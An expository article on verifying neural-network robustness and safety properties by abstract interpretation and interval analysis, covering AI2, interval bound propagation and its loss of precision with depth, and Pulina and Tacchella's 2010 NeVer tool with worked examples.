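# AI2 and the early use of abstract interpretation to certify neural networks

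## Certifying a neural network by abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation is a method for proving that a program behaves acceptably on every input in a set, without running it on each input. An analyst encloses the set in a simple geometric shape, works out what each step of the program does to that shape, and ends with a shape that contains every result the program could produce from those inputs. If every point in the final shape meets the requirement, so does the program's result on every input in the set. Patrick and Radhia Cousot founded the theory in 1977 for ordinary software. The method also applies to a trained neural network, because the network is a program made up of a long chain of multiplications, additions and comparisons.

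Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella made an early attempt in 2010, on a network with six neurons. In 2018 Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, in *AI2*, applied the method to image classifiers with 53,000 neurons. (The name stands for Abstract Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence.)

### Adversarial perturbations and local robustness

Most of this work tries to prove that small changes to an input won't change the label a network gives it. Interest in this property goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed that a barely noticeable change to a picture could make a network mislabel it. They found such changes by searching for whatever maximised the network's prediction error. The same change could also make a second network, trained on a different subset of the data, mislabel the picture, so an accident of one training run could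 not explain the errors.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute adversarial examples to the largely linear way in which networks compute. In a weighted sum over hundreds of pixels, many tiny changes that push the total the same way add up to a large one. Their explanation led to a fast attack, now known as FGSM, which computes a single noise pattern for an image and adds it, scaled by a small number ε. In one of the AI2 experiments, an FGSM change with ε = 0.3 made an undefended network classify a handwritten 0 as a 9. Researchers still study the problem, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) similarly defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input very close to a real one that makes the model give the wrong output.

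A neural network is locally robust around an input if it gives the same label to every input in a given region around that input, called the robustness region. A proof of local robustness for one picture of an 8 covers only the pictures near that 8. The label does not have to be right. A network that reads a certain 8 as a 3, and reads every nearby variant as a 3 as well, is locally robust there.

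An attack can disprove local robustness by finding a single counterexample, but it cannot prove robustness, because a failed search may have missed one. Similarly, Cousot (2008) says in *Abstract Interpretation* that debugging is not a sound verification method because it leaves out some executions.

Even a small image has too many possible variations to test one by one. Gehr and colleagues took a handwritten 8 from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of digits, and let each of the 84 pixels with an intensity above 0.915 (on a scale from 0 to 1) brighten independently to any value up to 1. With intensities stored as 64-bit numbers, this allows more than 10^1154 images. AI2 proved in a single run that a convolutional network labels all of them 8.

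Before AI2, researchers mostly got around the counting problem with constraint solvers. They wrote the network and the negated property as one logical formula and asked a solver whether any input satisfies it. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, works this way, and given enough time it either proves the property or returns a counterexample. But it can be slow. Albarghouthi notes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) that the problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every network. Abstract interpretation is faster, but it isn't guaranteed to give an answer.

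### The network and the property

A feedforward network passes a list of numbers through a fixed sequence of layers. In a fully connected layer each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the total. The most common choice in this literature is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with 0. If the matrix W holds the weights and the vector b the biases, the layer computes

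f(x) = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU(t) = max(0, t) for each neuron,

and the whole network N is the composition of its layers, each taking the output of the one before. To classify an image, one reads off the output neuron with the largest value. Convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across an image, fit the same formula: Gehr and colleagues rewrite them as one large matrix in which the filter's weights recur, with zeros everywhere else.

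In the lecture slides *Static Analysis for Machine Learning*, Urban (2024) writes a small network of this kind as a short Python program, with one assignment per weighted sum and one conditional per ReLU. The program has no loops, so analyzing a feedforward network takes only one pass from the first layer to the last. In ordinary software, a loop may run an unknown number of times, so an analysis has to find a shape that stays valid however often the loop repeats, and Cousot and others developed special techniques to make that search terminate.

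What should one prove about such a program? For a sorting routine the answer is that it sorts. Nobody can write down a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat, and Albarghouthi accordingly calls a proof of full correctness unrealistic for networks. One can still state narrower properties. Gehr and colleagues formalise a property as a pair (X, C), where X is a set of inputs and C a set of acceptable outputs. The network satisfies the property if

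N(x) ∈ C for every x in X.

Albarghouthi follows the older tradition of program proofs in calling the condition on inputs the precondition and the condition on outputs the postcondition. An input in X whose output falls outside C is a counterexample.

For local robustness, X is the robustness region and C contains all output vectors whose largest entry belongs to one label L. For example, suppose an image has three pixels with intensities 0.6, 0.85 and 0.9, and the brightening described above applies to pixels of at least 0.8. Then X consists of all triples whose first value is 0.6, whose second is between 0.85 and 1, and whose third is between 0.9 and 1.

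Other choices of X and C express requirements unrelated to perturbed images. Katz and colleagues checked a network that advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions. The network scores each possible action and recommends the one with the lowest score. One of their properties requires the score for taking no action to stay below 1,500 whenever the intruding aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away and the network's own aircraft is fast. Choosing the right pairs of X and C takes judgment, and Albarghouthi is among those who think it is the harder part of certifying a network.

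### Shapes in place of sets

For a function f and a set S, f(S) denotes the set of all f(x) with x in S. Ideally, one would verify (X, C) by computing N(X) and checking that it lies inside C. But X is usually infinite or too large to enumerate, so N(X) cannot be computed point by point. Abstract interpretation replaces the sets with shapes from a fixed family, called an abstract domain, whose members a computer can store in a few numbers and manipulate quickly.

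The abstraction function α maps a set of points to a shape that encloses it, and the concretization function γ maps a shape to the set of all points inside it. The shape α(X) must contain every point of X but may also contain others, so X ⊆ γ(α(X)).

Gehr and colleagues illustrate the idea with four points in the plane, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and three shapes that enclose them. The box is an upright rectangle from 0 to 2 horizontally and from 1 to 3 vertically. The zonotope, a centrally symmetric convex shape, is here a hexagon that looks like the box with its top-left and bottom-right corners cut off. The polyhedron can be any convex shape with flat sides, and here it is the smallest one that contains the four points. The fewer points a shape contains beyond those that can really occur, the more precise it is. As a rough measure, the box contains nine points with whole-number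 coordinates, the zonotope seven and the polyhedron five. More precise shapes take longer to compute with, so boxes are the fastest of the three and polyhedra the slowest.

The computation itself needs, for each operation f in the network, a rule f# that takes a shape before the operation to a shape after it. Such a rule is an abstract transformer. It is sound if

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)) for every shape a.

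This condition means that applying the real operation to any point inside the shape a gives a point inside the new shape. It doesn't limit how many other points the new shape may contain, so a rule that always returns the shape containing every point is sound but useless.

Sound rules for single operations combine into a sound rule for the whole network. Suppose f# and g# are sound for f and g, and the network applies f and then g. Then

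g(f(γ(a))) ⊆ g(γ(f#(a))) ⊆ γ(g#(f#(a))).

The left-hand inclusion holds because f# is sound and because feeding g a larger set can only enlarge the set of its results. The right-hand one is the soundness of g#, applied to the shape f#(a). Repeating the argument layer by layer gives a rule N# for a network of any depth. The certificate then follows from one check on the last shape:

if γ(N#(α(X))) ⊆ C, then N(x) ∈ C for every x in X.

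This division of labour is much of the appeal, because someone who wants to analyse a new type of layer only has to design and justify one rule for it, without changing the others. The drawback is that errors also pass from layer to layer. Once a rule has added extra points to a shape, the next rule is applied to them as if they were real outputs of the previous layer, and it may add more of its own.

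The guarantee also applies only to the network as the theorem models it. Most of these proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers round. Albarghouthi discusses this gap in connection with constraint solvers, citing a 2020 result by Kai Jia and Martin Rinard that networks verified over the real numbers may not be robust when run on a computer. An implementation of abstract interpretation has the same problem, and must round its own bounds outwards to stay sound.

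### What a failed proof means

A method is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it certifies every true one. Abstract interpretation with the shapes above is sound but incomplete, and the four points show how it can fail to certify a true property. The map from (x1, x2) to (2x1 − x2, x2) gives the four points first coordinates of −1, 1, −1 and 2, so they all meet the requirement that the first coordinate be at least −2. The lowest first coordinate in the zonotope's image is −2, which is still enough for a proof. In the box's image it is −3, so the proof fails.

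The offending value comes from the corner (0, 3), which the box includes even though it is not one of the inputs. A violation that occurs in the enclosing shape but not in the network's real behaviour is a spurious counterexample, and Cousot calls the resulting report a false alarm. Urban's slides therefore give the analysis two verdicts, "stable" if the final shape lies inside the acceptable outputs and "alarm" otherwise, with no verdict of "unstable".

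When the analysis raises an alarm, the network may misclassify something in the region, or the shapes may have been too loose, and the final shape is not enough to tell which. Settling the question requires an attack that finds a misclassified input, a more precise domain, or a complete solver such as Reluplex. A low rate of certified images can therefore mean either that the network is fragile or that the analysis is imprecise.

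Cousot explains that the correctness of programs is undecidable, so any automatic tool must run forever, give a wrong answer, or raise a false alarm on some programs. ReLU networks, however, have no loops and consist of finitely many linear pieces, which is why Reluplex can be both sound and complete for them. False alarms are therefore avoidable for these networks, and abstract interpretation allows them in exchange for speed.

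### A network small enough to solve by hand

Gehr and colleagues demonstrate AI2 on a network with two inputs, two outputs and a single layer. Its weights are (2, −1) for output 1 and (0, 1) for output 2, with no bias. It therefore computes the map of the previous example and then applies ReLU:

y1 = max(0, 2x1 − x2), y2 = max(0, x2).

Take the hexagonal zonotope around the four points as the robustness region. It has the description

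x1 = 1 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e2,
x2 = 2 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e3,

where e1, e2 and e3 range independently over [−1, 1]. These variables are noise symbols (AI2 calls them error terms). Because e1 occurs in both lines, the two inputs tend to rise and fall together, and this is what cuts the corners off the box. The property is that the network assigns label 2 throughout the region, which Gehr and colleagues write as y2 ≥ y1. A tie thus counts in favour of label 2.

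The exact answer takes a few lines. Since x2 is at least 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, it is always positive, and ReLU leaves it alone: y2 = x2. The other neuron receives

2x1 − x2 = 0.5e1 + e2 − 0.5e3,

which ranges from −2 to 2. A ReLU neuron whose input can be negative or positive within the region is an unstable neuron, and all the difficulty of the example sits in this one. There are two cases.

- If 2x1 − x2 is negative, then y1 = 0 and y2 − y1 = x2, which is at least 1.
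- If 2x1 − x2 is zero or positive, then y1 = 2x1 − x2 and y2 − y1 = 2x2 − 2x1 = 2 − e2 + e3, which is at least 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

So y2 ≥ y1 everywhere in the region, and the property holds. The smallest difference is exactly 0, and the network attains it when e2 = 1 and e3 = −1, whatever the value of e1. Those inputs form the edge of the hexagon from (1, 1) to (2, 2). The six corners confirm the calculation:

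| Input (x1, x2) | Before ReLU | Output (y1, y2) | y2 − y1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 0 |
| (2, 3) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) | 2 |
| (1, 3) | (−1, 3) | (0, 3) | 3 |
| (0, 2) | (−2, 2) | (0, 2) | 2 |

Checking the corners would have been enough in this example, because y2 − y1 is the smaller of two linear expressions, x2 and 2x2 − 2x1, and such a function always takes its minimum over a convex polygon at a corner. Deeper networks mix ReLUs with positive and negative weights and lose this form, so checking corners proves nothing about them in general.

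The example is small but hard to certify. The box around the four points includes the corner (2, 1), which lies outside the hexagon. The output there is (3, 1), so label 1 wins, and an analysis that starts from the box cannot prove the property, however carefully it handles the ReLU. An analysis that starts from the hexagon has no slack either, because the two outputs are equal along the edge from (1, 1) to (2, 2). If it adds even one point where label 1 wins, the proof fails.

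## Interval bounds, layer by layer

A box stores a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron. For a layer of weights, the centre c = (l + u)/2 and the radius r = (u − l)/2 are easier to work with. The neuron's value lies between c − r and c + r.

### The rules and their cost

An affine layer computes Wx + b. If the inputs lie in a box with centre c and radius r (both now lists with one entry per neuron), the outputs lie in the box with

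centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every minus sign removed. To see why, look at a single output. Each input equals its centre plus some deviation, which can be no larger than that input's radius. The output moves away from its own centre by the sum of these deviations, each times its weight. That sum is largest when every deviation has its full size and the same sign as its weight, and the total is then one entry of |W|r. Reversing all the signs gives the smallest value.

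The activation function is easier. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its smallest and largest values over an interval [l, u] are ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). The same is true of sigmoid and tanh. Max pooling, which replaces each small block of values with the largest, also never decreases when one of its inputs grows. Its lower bound is the largest of the lower bounds in the block, and its upper bound is the largest of the upper bounds. If a block holds 0, 1, 2 and −4, and each value may move by 0.5 either way, the result lies between 1.5 and 2.5.

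Box bounds take little computation. An affine layer needs one multiplication by W and one by |W|. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, point out that working with the end points directly would take four multiplications. They put the total computation at about two forward passes, or ordinary runs of the network on a single input. Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, bounded a network with six layers of 500 neurons in 0.0012 seconds on a graphics processor. Box bounds are still in use partly because they are quick to compute. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), for example, build them into a training method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*.

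### Exact for one layer

For a single affine layer whose input region is a box, the range computed for each output is exact. A box lets each input vary independently, so some point in the box reaches the output's upper bound and another reaches its lower bound. The ranges are still exact after ReLU is applied.

What the box loses is the connection between outputs. Take a layer with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and the weights

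W = ((1, 1), (1, −1)),

so that the outputs are s = x1 + x2 and t = x1 − x2. Each output ranges over exactly [−2, 2], and the box is the square with those sides. But s and t can't both be 2, since that would require x1 = 2. The pairs that do occur fill a diamond with its corners at the midpoints of the square's sides, which is half of the square's area.

The bounds become loose only when a later operation combines s and t. The next layer's rule is exact for the square, but for some outputs the extreme value over the square lies at a corner that no input reaches. Max pooling can lose precision in the same way. If one value in a block is x and the other is −x, with x between −1 and 1, the larger is never negative, but the box rule gives [−1, 1].

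### The running example

In the network solved by hand above, the region is a hexagon, so a box analysis has to begin by enclosing it. The smallest box has x1 between 0 and 2 and x2 between 1 and 3, which means centre (1, 2) and radius (1, 1). The affine rule gives

centre (2·1 − 1·2, 2) = (0, 2) and radius (2·1 + 1·1, 1) = (3, 1).

| | True range over the hexagon | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 before ReLU | [−2, 2] | [−3, 3] |
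| Output 2 before ReLU | [1, 3] | [1, 3] |
| Output 1 after ReLU | [0, 2] | [0, 3] |
| Output 2 after ReLU | [1, 3] | [1, 3] |
| Output 2 minus output 1 | [0, 3] | [−2, 3] |

The property requires the last row to be at least 0. The box gives a lower bound of 1 − 3 = −2, so the proof fails even though the property is true.

The value −2 comes from the corner (2, 1), which lies outside the hexagon, so in this case the entire loss of precision happens before the network computes anything.

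In other networks, the input region is already a box, and the loss of precision arises between layers. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows a small example with two inputs between −1 and 1. The network chooses label 1 throughout the region, because output 2 minus output 1 never exceeds −0.3. Boxes computed layer by layer give an upper bound of 0.6 on this difference, so the proof fails.

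One such loss, at the last layer, is easy to avoid. The last layer of a classifier usually has no activation function, and the property concerns differences between its outputs, so Gowal and colleagues subtract the weights first and bound the difference in a single step. Suppose the last layer computes y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 + x2 + 1, with both inputs between −1 and 1. Separate boxes give y1 in [−2, 2] and y2 in [−1, 3], so the lower bound on y2 − y1 is −3. Subtracting first cancels x1 and x2, and the difference is exactly 1. This removes the loss from the last layer only, because the ReLUs prevent the earlier layers from being merged.

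### Growth with depth

Stacking copies of the layer from the diamond example shows how quickly precision losses add up. Every layer uses the same W, the inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the biases are large enough to keep every neuron's lower bound at or above zero. ReLU then changes nothing, so all the lost precision comes from the affine layers.

With the bias (2, 2), the first layer outputs x1 + x2 + 2 and x1 − x2 + 2. The box gives [0, 4] for each, which is exact. The second layer adds and subtracts these two values. The sum cancels x2 and the difference cancels x1, so with the bias (0, 4) the outputs are 2x1 + 4 and 2x2 + 4. Both range over [2, 6], but the box rule adds the radii, 2 + 2 = 4, and gives [0, 8]. The first output could reach 8 only if both neurons of the previous layer were at 4, a corner of the square that no input reaches.

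Applying W twice multiplies the input by 2, so the true half-width doubles every two layers, while the box's half-width doubles at every layer.

| Layers | True half-width | Box half-width | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 64 | 8 |
| 10 | 32 | 1,024 | 32 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |

Mao and colleagues prove the general version for networks without activation functions, which also covers a ReLU network whose neurons all stay active. If every input may vary by ε, the exact radii of the outputs are the row sums of |W_L ⋯ W_1| times ε, while the box radii are the row sums of |W_L| ⋯ |W_1| times ε. The box formula takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, so positive and negative terms cannot cancel. For two layers, the formulas agree exactly when, for each input and output, all nonzero products of weights along the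 paths between them have the same sign. The example fails this condition because x2 reaches the first output along one path with weight 1 and another with weight −1.

The matrix W isn't unusual. Divided by √2, it is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the plane without changing any lengths. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, study chains of randomly chosen orthogonal layers with n neurons each. Every layer multiplies the box radius by about √(2n/π), while the exact radius for the whole chain stays near √(2n/π) however long the chain is. For n = 100 the factor is about 8, so after three layers the box radius is around 500 and the exact one is still about 8. They call this growth in the box the wrapping effect, a term from the study of dynamical systems. The same thing happens if you turn a square by 45 degrees, draw an upright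 square around it, and repeat with the new square. After eight turns the original square would be back where it started, but the drawn one is 16 times as wide.

Random weights give similar results. For two layers without activation functions and with normally distributed weights, Mao and colleagues compare the expected exact radius with the expected box radius. With 500 neurons between the layers, the ratio of exact to box radius is about 0.056, so the box is about 18 times too wide. The ratio shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of neurons, and exponentially with depth. By their bound, six layers of 500 neurons make the box more than 5,000 times too wide.

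These results concern networks before training. Ordinary training doesn't seem to fix the problem, though training could in principle. For four networks trained in the usual way, Szász and Bánhelyi let each input vary over an interval of width 0.02 and compared the average width of the output intervals from boxes with the width from a symbolic method. The symbolic method describes each neuron by a linear expression instead of two numbers. It still overestimates the true range, so the gap between the boxes and the true range is larger than the gap between the two methods.

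| Network | Box | Symbolic method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 50 | 4.70 | 0.62 | about 8 |
| 3 layers of 100 | 9.62 | 0.56 | about 17 |
| 6 layers of 500 | 35.15 | 0.08 | about 440 |
| 4 layers of 1,024 | 1,088.51 | 1.20 | about 900 |

The widest network has the worst ratio even though it isn't the deepest, which fits the theory's prediction that width matters too. Box bounds are also loose after training against attacks. Mao and colleagues measured a four-layer classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, after training it on images altered to fool it. For very small regions, the exact radius was about a thousandth of the box radius. Training on the box bounds instead, which is called interval bound propagation (IBP), raised the ratio to 0.80.

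### The dependency problem

Interval arithmetic had this weakness long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Ramon Moore's *Interval Analysis* (1966) was the first book on the subject. According to Alefeld and Mayer (2000), in *Interval analysis theory and applications*, it grew out of his doctoral thesis, and several of its ideas had already appeared in a paper by Sunaga that found little attention. Moore wanted computers to deliver guaranteed bounds on their own numerical errors. The rules he sets out in *Practical aspects of interval computation* (1968) include

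[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d] and [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c],

and the box rule for affine layers amounts to applying these to a weighted sum.

Each rule is exact if its two operands can vary independently. If both operands depend on the same variable, the resulting interval may be too wide, which is called the dependency problem. Albarghouthi's example is a network that computes x + (−x). The output is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1 the interval rules give [−1, 1]. Krukowski and colleagues add 1 + x + 2y to 1 − x − 2y + z, with all three variables between −1 and 1. The sum is 2 + z, which lies in [1, 3], but interval arithmetic gives [−5, 9].

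Intervals give exact ranges for a single affine layer because each input occurs only once in each output. In a deeper network, an output written in terms of the original inputs contains each input once for every path that connects them. In the example with W, there are two such paths after two layers and 512 after ten. Szász and Bánhelyi name this dependency as the main reason that intervals overestimate a network's outputs.

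An interval can also be wide because the calculation magnifies uncertainty in its input. Moore works through a sequence in which each number is 1 minus n times the one before, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the starting value is only known to lie between 0.63 and 0.64, the seventh step gives [−39.6, 10.8]. Each step uses the previous number just once, so the interval is exact, and some starting value between 0.63 and 0.64 really does lead to −39.6. The calculation magnifies the initial uncertainty 5,040 times. A network can be just as sensitive to its inputs, and then no choice of shape will make the bounds narrow.

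When dependency makes the bounds too wide, Moore's remedy is to split the input intervals into pieces, run the calculation on each piece and take the union of the results. He reports that for expressions built from the four arithmetic operations, small enough pieces bring the bounds as close to the true range as desired. Splitting [0, 1] into ten equal parts shrinks the answer for x + (−x) from [−1, 1] to [−0.1, 0.1]. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Just halving the range of each of the 84 brightened pixels in the picture of the 8 would produce 2^84 boxes, about 2 × 10^25, and the network would have to process each one.

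## The 2010 interval method of Pulina and Tacchella

Splitting the input region into pieces is impractical for an image with 84 free pixels, but it can work for a network with only a few inputs. Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, analysed a network that predicts the position of a robot arm from the angles of its six joints. They bounded the network's behaviour with intervals and used a constraint solver to find the parts of the input region that mattered. When the bounds were too loose, their tool, NeVer (Neural networks Verifier), tightened them and tried again.

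### Interval analyses before 2010

Pulina and Tacchella believed they were the first to investigate formal verification of this kind of trained model. They did not cite several earlier methods that gave guaranteed bounds for networks.

In the mid-1990s, Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* described a way to turn networks into readable if-then rules, such as "every input in this box belongs to class C". To prove a rule, his method, validity interval analysis, assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction. It gives every neuron an interval and limits the output neuron's interval to values that would mean a different class. It then repeats two phases that narrow the intervals. The forward phase bounds each neuron using the layer before it, much like the box rule. The backward phase uses a neuron's interval to narrow the intervals of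 the neurons that feed it. For example, if x1 and x2 both lie in [0, 1] and their sum may be at most 0.5, neither can exceed 0.5. If at some point no values fit all the intervals, the rule is proved.

The backward phase uses the property itself, which a plain box analysis does not use. But Thrun still stores each layer's result as separate intervals, and he acknowledges that handling the layers independently makes the bounds too cautious and can keep the method from confirming a correct rule.

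Thrun tried it on a network with five hidden neurons (neurons between the inputs and the outputs) that modelled a five-joint robot arm. An arm configuration counted as safe if the tip stayed above the table. Starting from single configurations, he enlarged the box around each one as long as the proof succeeded. One of the resulting rules requires only that the second joint angle is at most 90.5 degrees and the third at most 27.3 degrees, and it covers 17.1% of all configurations. The rules became much smaller near the boundary between safe and unsafe. The first 100 covered 47.8% of the space on average, and 10,000 covered 84.4%.

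De Weerdt, Chu and Mulder (2009), in *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis*, used intervals to find a network's maximum output over a range of inputs. Some controllers need this maximum because they choose the action for which a network predicts the highest reward. The method computes an interval for the output over a box of inputs. If the upper end is below a value that the network is already known to reach, it discards the box. Otherwise it halves the box and continues with the halves. This is guaranteed to find the maximum to any desired accuracy. Finding both the maximum and the minimum this way would settle the kind of property that Pulina and Tacchella set out to prove a year later.

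Zakrzewski's work on aircraft software, from around 2001, also gave guarantees but didn't propagate intervals. His European patent, *EP 1250648 B1* (2003), uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. Testing a network at many points and using the constants to limit how much its output can change between them gives a bound everywhere. One application was a network that replaces a look-up table in a fuel gauge. In the corresponding American patent, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, he argues that such a network should be no harder to certify than the table.

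*Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018), a survey that Pulina and Tacchella co-wrote, calls Zakrzewski's approach analytical and names the 2010 paper as the first on automated verification. That seems too generous, since Thrun's earlier procedure also proves properties of networks automatically, although he used it to extract rules.

### The network and the safety property

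NeVer handles networks with one hidden layer and one output. Hidden neuron j computes a weighted sum y_j of the inputs plus a bias, and applies the sigmoid function

σ(r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r)),

which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The output is another weighted sum,

ν(x) = c_1σ(y_1) + … + c_mσ(y_m) + d.

Each input has a permitted interval, and together these form a box I. The network is safe if

l ≤ ν(x) ≤ h for every x in I,

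where l and h are chosen limits. Pulina and Tacchella mention the reach of an industrial robot and the dose of a drug as quantities that need such limits. Unlike local robustness, this property covers the whole permitted input range and involves no labels.

### A staircase around the sigmoid

Pulina and Tacchella enclosed the sigmoid's curve in a staircase of small rectangles. The box rule already gives exact bounds for a single sigmoid, but they wanted to describe the network to a solver using only linear constraints joined by "and" and "or", and the sigmoid is not linear.

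The curve is steepest at 0, where its slope is 1/4. Over a stretch of width p it can therefore rise by at most p/4:

0 ≤ σ(x + p) − σ(x) ≤ p/4.

The method divides the horizontal axis into steps of width p. If x lies between kp and (k + 1)p for some whole number k, then σ(x) lies between σ(kp) and σ(kp) + p/4. At the far left, where the curve is below p/4, the enclosure is [0, p/4], and at the far right it is [1 − p/4, 1].

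With p = 0.5, every rectangle is 0.125 high. Between 0 and 0.5 the sigmoid rises from 0.5 to 0.622 and the rectangle reaches 0.625, so it fits almost perfectly. Between 1 and 1.5 the sigmoid rises from 0.731 to 0.818, but the rectangle reaches 0.856. The staircase is loosest where the curve is flat, because the steepest part of the curve sets the height of every rectangle.

For a given input x, the staircase makes the output uncertain by at most p/4 times the sum of the absolute values of the weights c_j. Halving p halves this bound. The enclosure is sound for every p (Pulina and Tacchella call this "consistent").

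### The refinement loop

After training the network, NeVer repeats four steps.

1. It builds the staircase network for the current p.
2. It asks the solver HySAT for an input at which the enclosed output can leave [l, h]. If there is none, the network is safe and the loop ends.
3. Otherwise HySAT returns a small box of inputs. NeVer runs the real network on the midpoint of that box. If the output is outside [l, h], the network is unsafe and the loop ends.
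4. If the output is inside, the counterexample counts as spurious. NeVer divides p by a fixed number r and starts again.

Pulina and Tacchella call this counterexample-triggered abstraction refinement. The name is adapted from counterexample-guided refinement, an established technique in which a spurious counterexample shows where the enclosure needs more detail. In NeVer, a spurious counterexample shows only that more detail is needed, and p shrinks by the same factor for every neuron. Pulina and Tacchella do not prove that the loop always ends, but write that they hope to reach an answer within a reasonable number of refinements.

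### What the solver searches

The condition that HySAT is supposed to check is harder to pin down. Pulina and Tacchella write it, for the staircase network ν_p, as

ν_p([x]) ⊆ [l, h] for every box [x] inside I.

Read literally, this condition can be checked without a solver. Enlarging the input box never shrinks the output interval, so the condition holds for every box inside I exactly when it holds for I itself, which a single pass of interval arithmetic can check. Refinement would then achieve little, because even an infinitely fine staircase gives only the ordinary box analysis, with its dependency problem.

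Suppose a network has one input x between −2 and 2, two hidden neurons that both receive x, and the output σ(x) − σ(x), which is always 0. We want to prove that the output stays within ±0.1. Over the whole input interval the sigmoid ranges from 0.119 to 0.881, so interval arithmetic gives about ±0.76 for the difference, and no value of p can improve on that.

If the solver instead considers one value of x at a time, both neurons fall on the same step of the staircase, so their outputs differ by at most p/4. For p = 0.5 this bound is 0.125, which is too large for the proof. With r = 1.1, the next values of p are 0.455, 0.413 and 0.376. The last gives a bound of 0.094, and the proof succeeds. The argument is still sound, because the staircase encloses the real output at each x.

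Pulina and Tacchella don't publish the formula they gave to HySAT, but their results fit a search over individual inputs, or very small boxes, much better than the literal reading. As p shrinks, the solver's formula grows and its running time rises sharply, which a single interval calculation would not explain. Their repair experiment also uses the successive counterexamples as different inputs, whereas under the literal reading the solver could return all of I every time.

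The way HySAT's successor, iSAT, works supports the same conclusion. *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT* (Grundt, Jurj and colleagues, 2022) describes a solver that picks a variable, splits its interval and keeps one part. It then narrows the other intervals forwards and backwards through the constraints, as Thrun did. If an interval becomes empty, the solver goes back and tries another part. When no part is left, it has proved that the formula has no solution. Often it ends with only a candidate, a box that might contain a solution. This would explain why NeVer receives boxes as counterexamples and has to test a midpoint.

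The five cases in the published definition of the staircase also do not cover an interval [xa, xb] that starts in the far-left part of the curve and ends in the far-right part. Its enclosure has to be [0, 1]. A wide input box can easily produce such an interval, but a single input never does.

### The robot arm

The case study concerns the PUMA 500, an industrial arm with six joints. Pulina and Tacchella used a simulator to produce 141 training examples, each pairing six joint angles with the position of the arm's hand along one axis. All positions lay within 0.35 m of the centre, the range they considered safe. They wanted to prove that the trained network never predicts a position outside this range.

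The 2010 network had six inputs, three hidden neurons and one output neuron, so only four neurons computed anything. Gehr and colleagues describe it as having 6 neurons, as does *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017), but six is the number of inputs.

The network was accurate by the usual standards. Pulina and Tacchella retrained it 141 times, each time leaving out one example and then predicting it. The root mean square error was 0.024 m and the largest error was 0.123 m. They then ran NeVer with p = 0.5 and r = 1.1 for several output ranges.

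| Output range | Result | Loops | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.350 m | unsafe | 8 | 1.95 s |
| ±0.450 m | unsafe | 9 | 3.15 s |
| ±0.550 m | unsafe | 12 | 6.87 s |
| ±0.575 m | safe | 11 | 6.16 s |
| ±0.600 m | safe | 1 | 0.79 s |
| ±0.650 m | safe | 1 | 0.80 s |

NeVer reports "unsafe" only after running the real network on a concrete input, so the network does predict positions more than 0.55 m from the centre. The largest deviation therefore lies between 0.55 and 0.575 m. The failure at ±0.35 m was caused by the network, not the enclosure, because the network exceeds that target by at least 0.2 m, about eight times its typical error. The error estimate came from configurations like those in the training set, and the bad predictions occur at other configurations.

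The hardest cases were the two closest to the true limit. Eleven loops reduced p from 0.5 to about 0.19, whereas the starting value was enough for ±0.6 m. Pulina and Tacchella do not give the joint angle ranges, so it is unclear how large a set of arm positions the certificate covers.

### The price of a finer staircase

Pulina and Tacchella tested whether they could start with a very small p and skip the loop. They used the easy range of ±0.65 m, where a single loop gives an answer for each of the three values of p.

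| p | Variables | Clauses | HySAT time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 s |
| 0.05 | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30.26 s |
| 0.005 | 50,774 | 443,400 | 96,116 s |

The last run took about 27 hours. The number of variables grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, but the running time grew 233-fold and then more than 3,000-fold, possibly because the solver has to check combinations of steps. Using ten times as many steps for each of three neurons gives a thousand times as many combinations, and with ten hidden neurons it would give ten billion times as many. A solver can rule out many combinations at once, but this is still a bad trend for a network of any size. Pulina and Tacchella conclude that it is better to start with a coarse staircase and refine it only when necessary.

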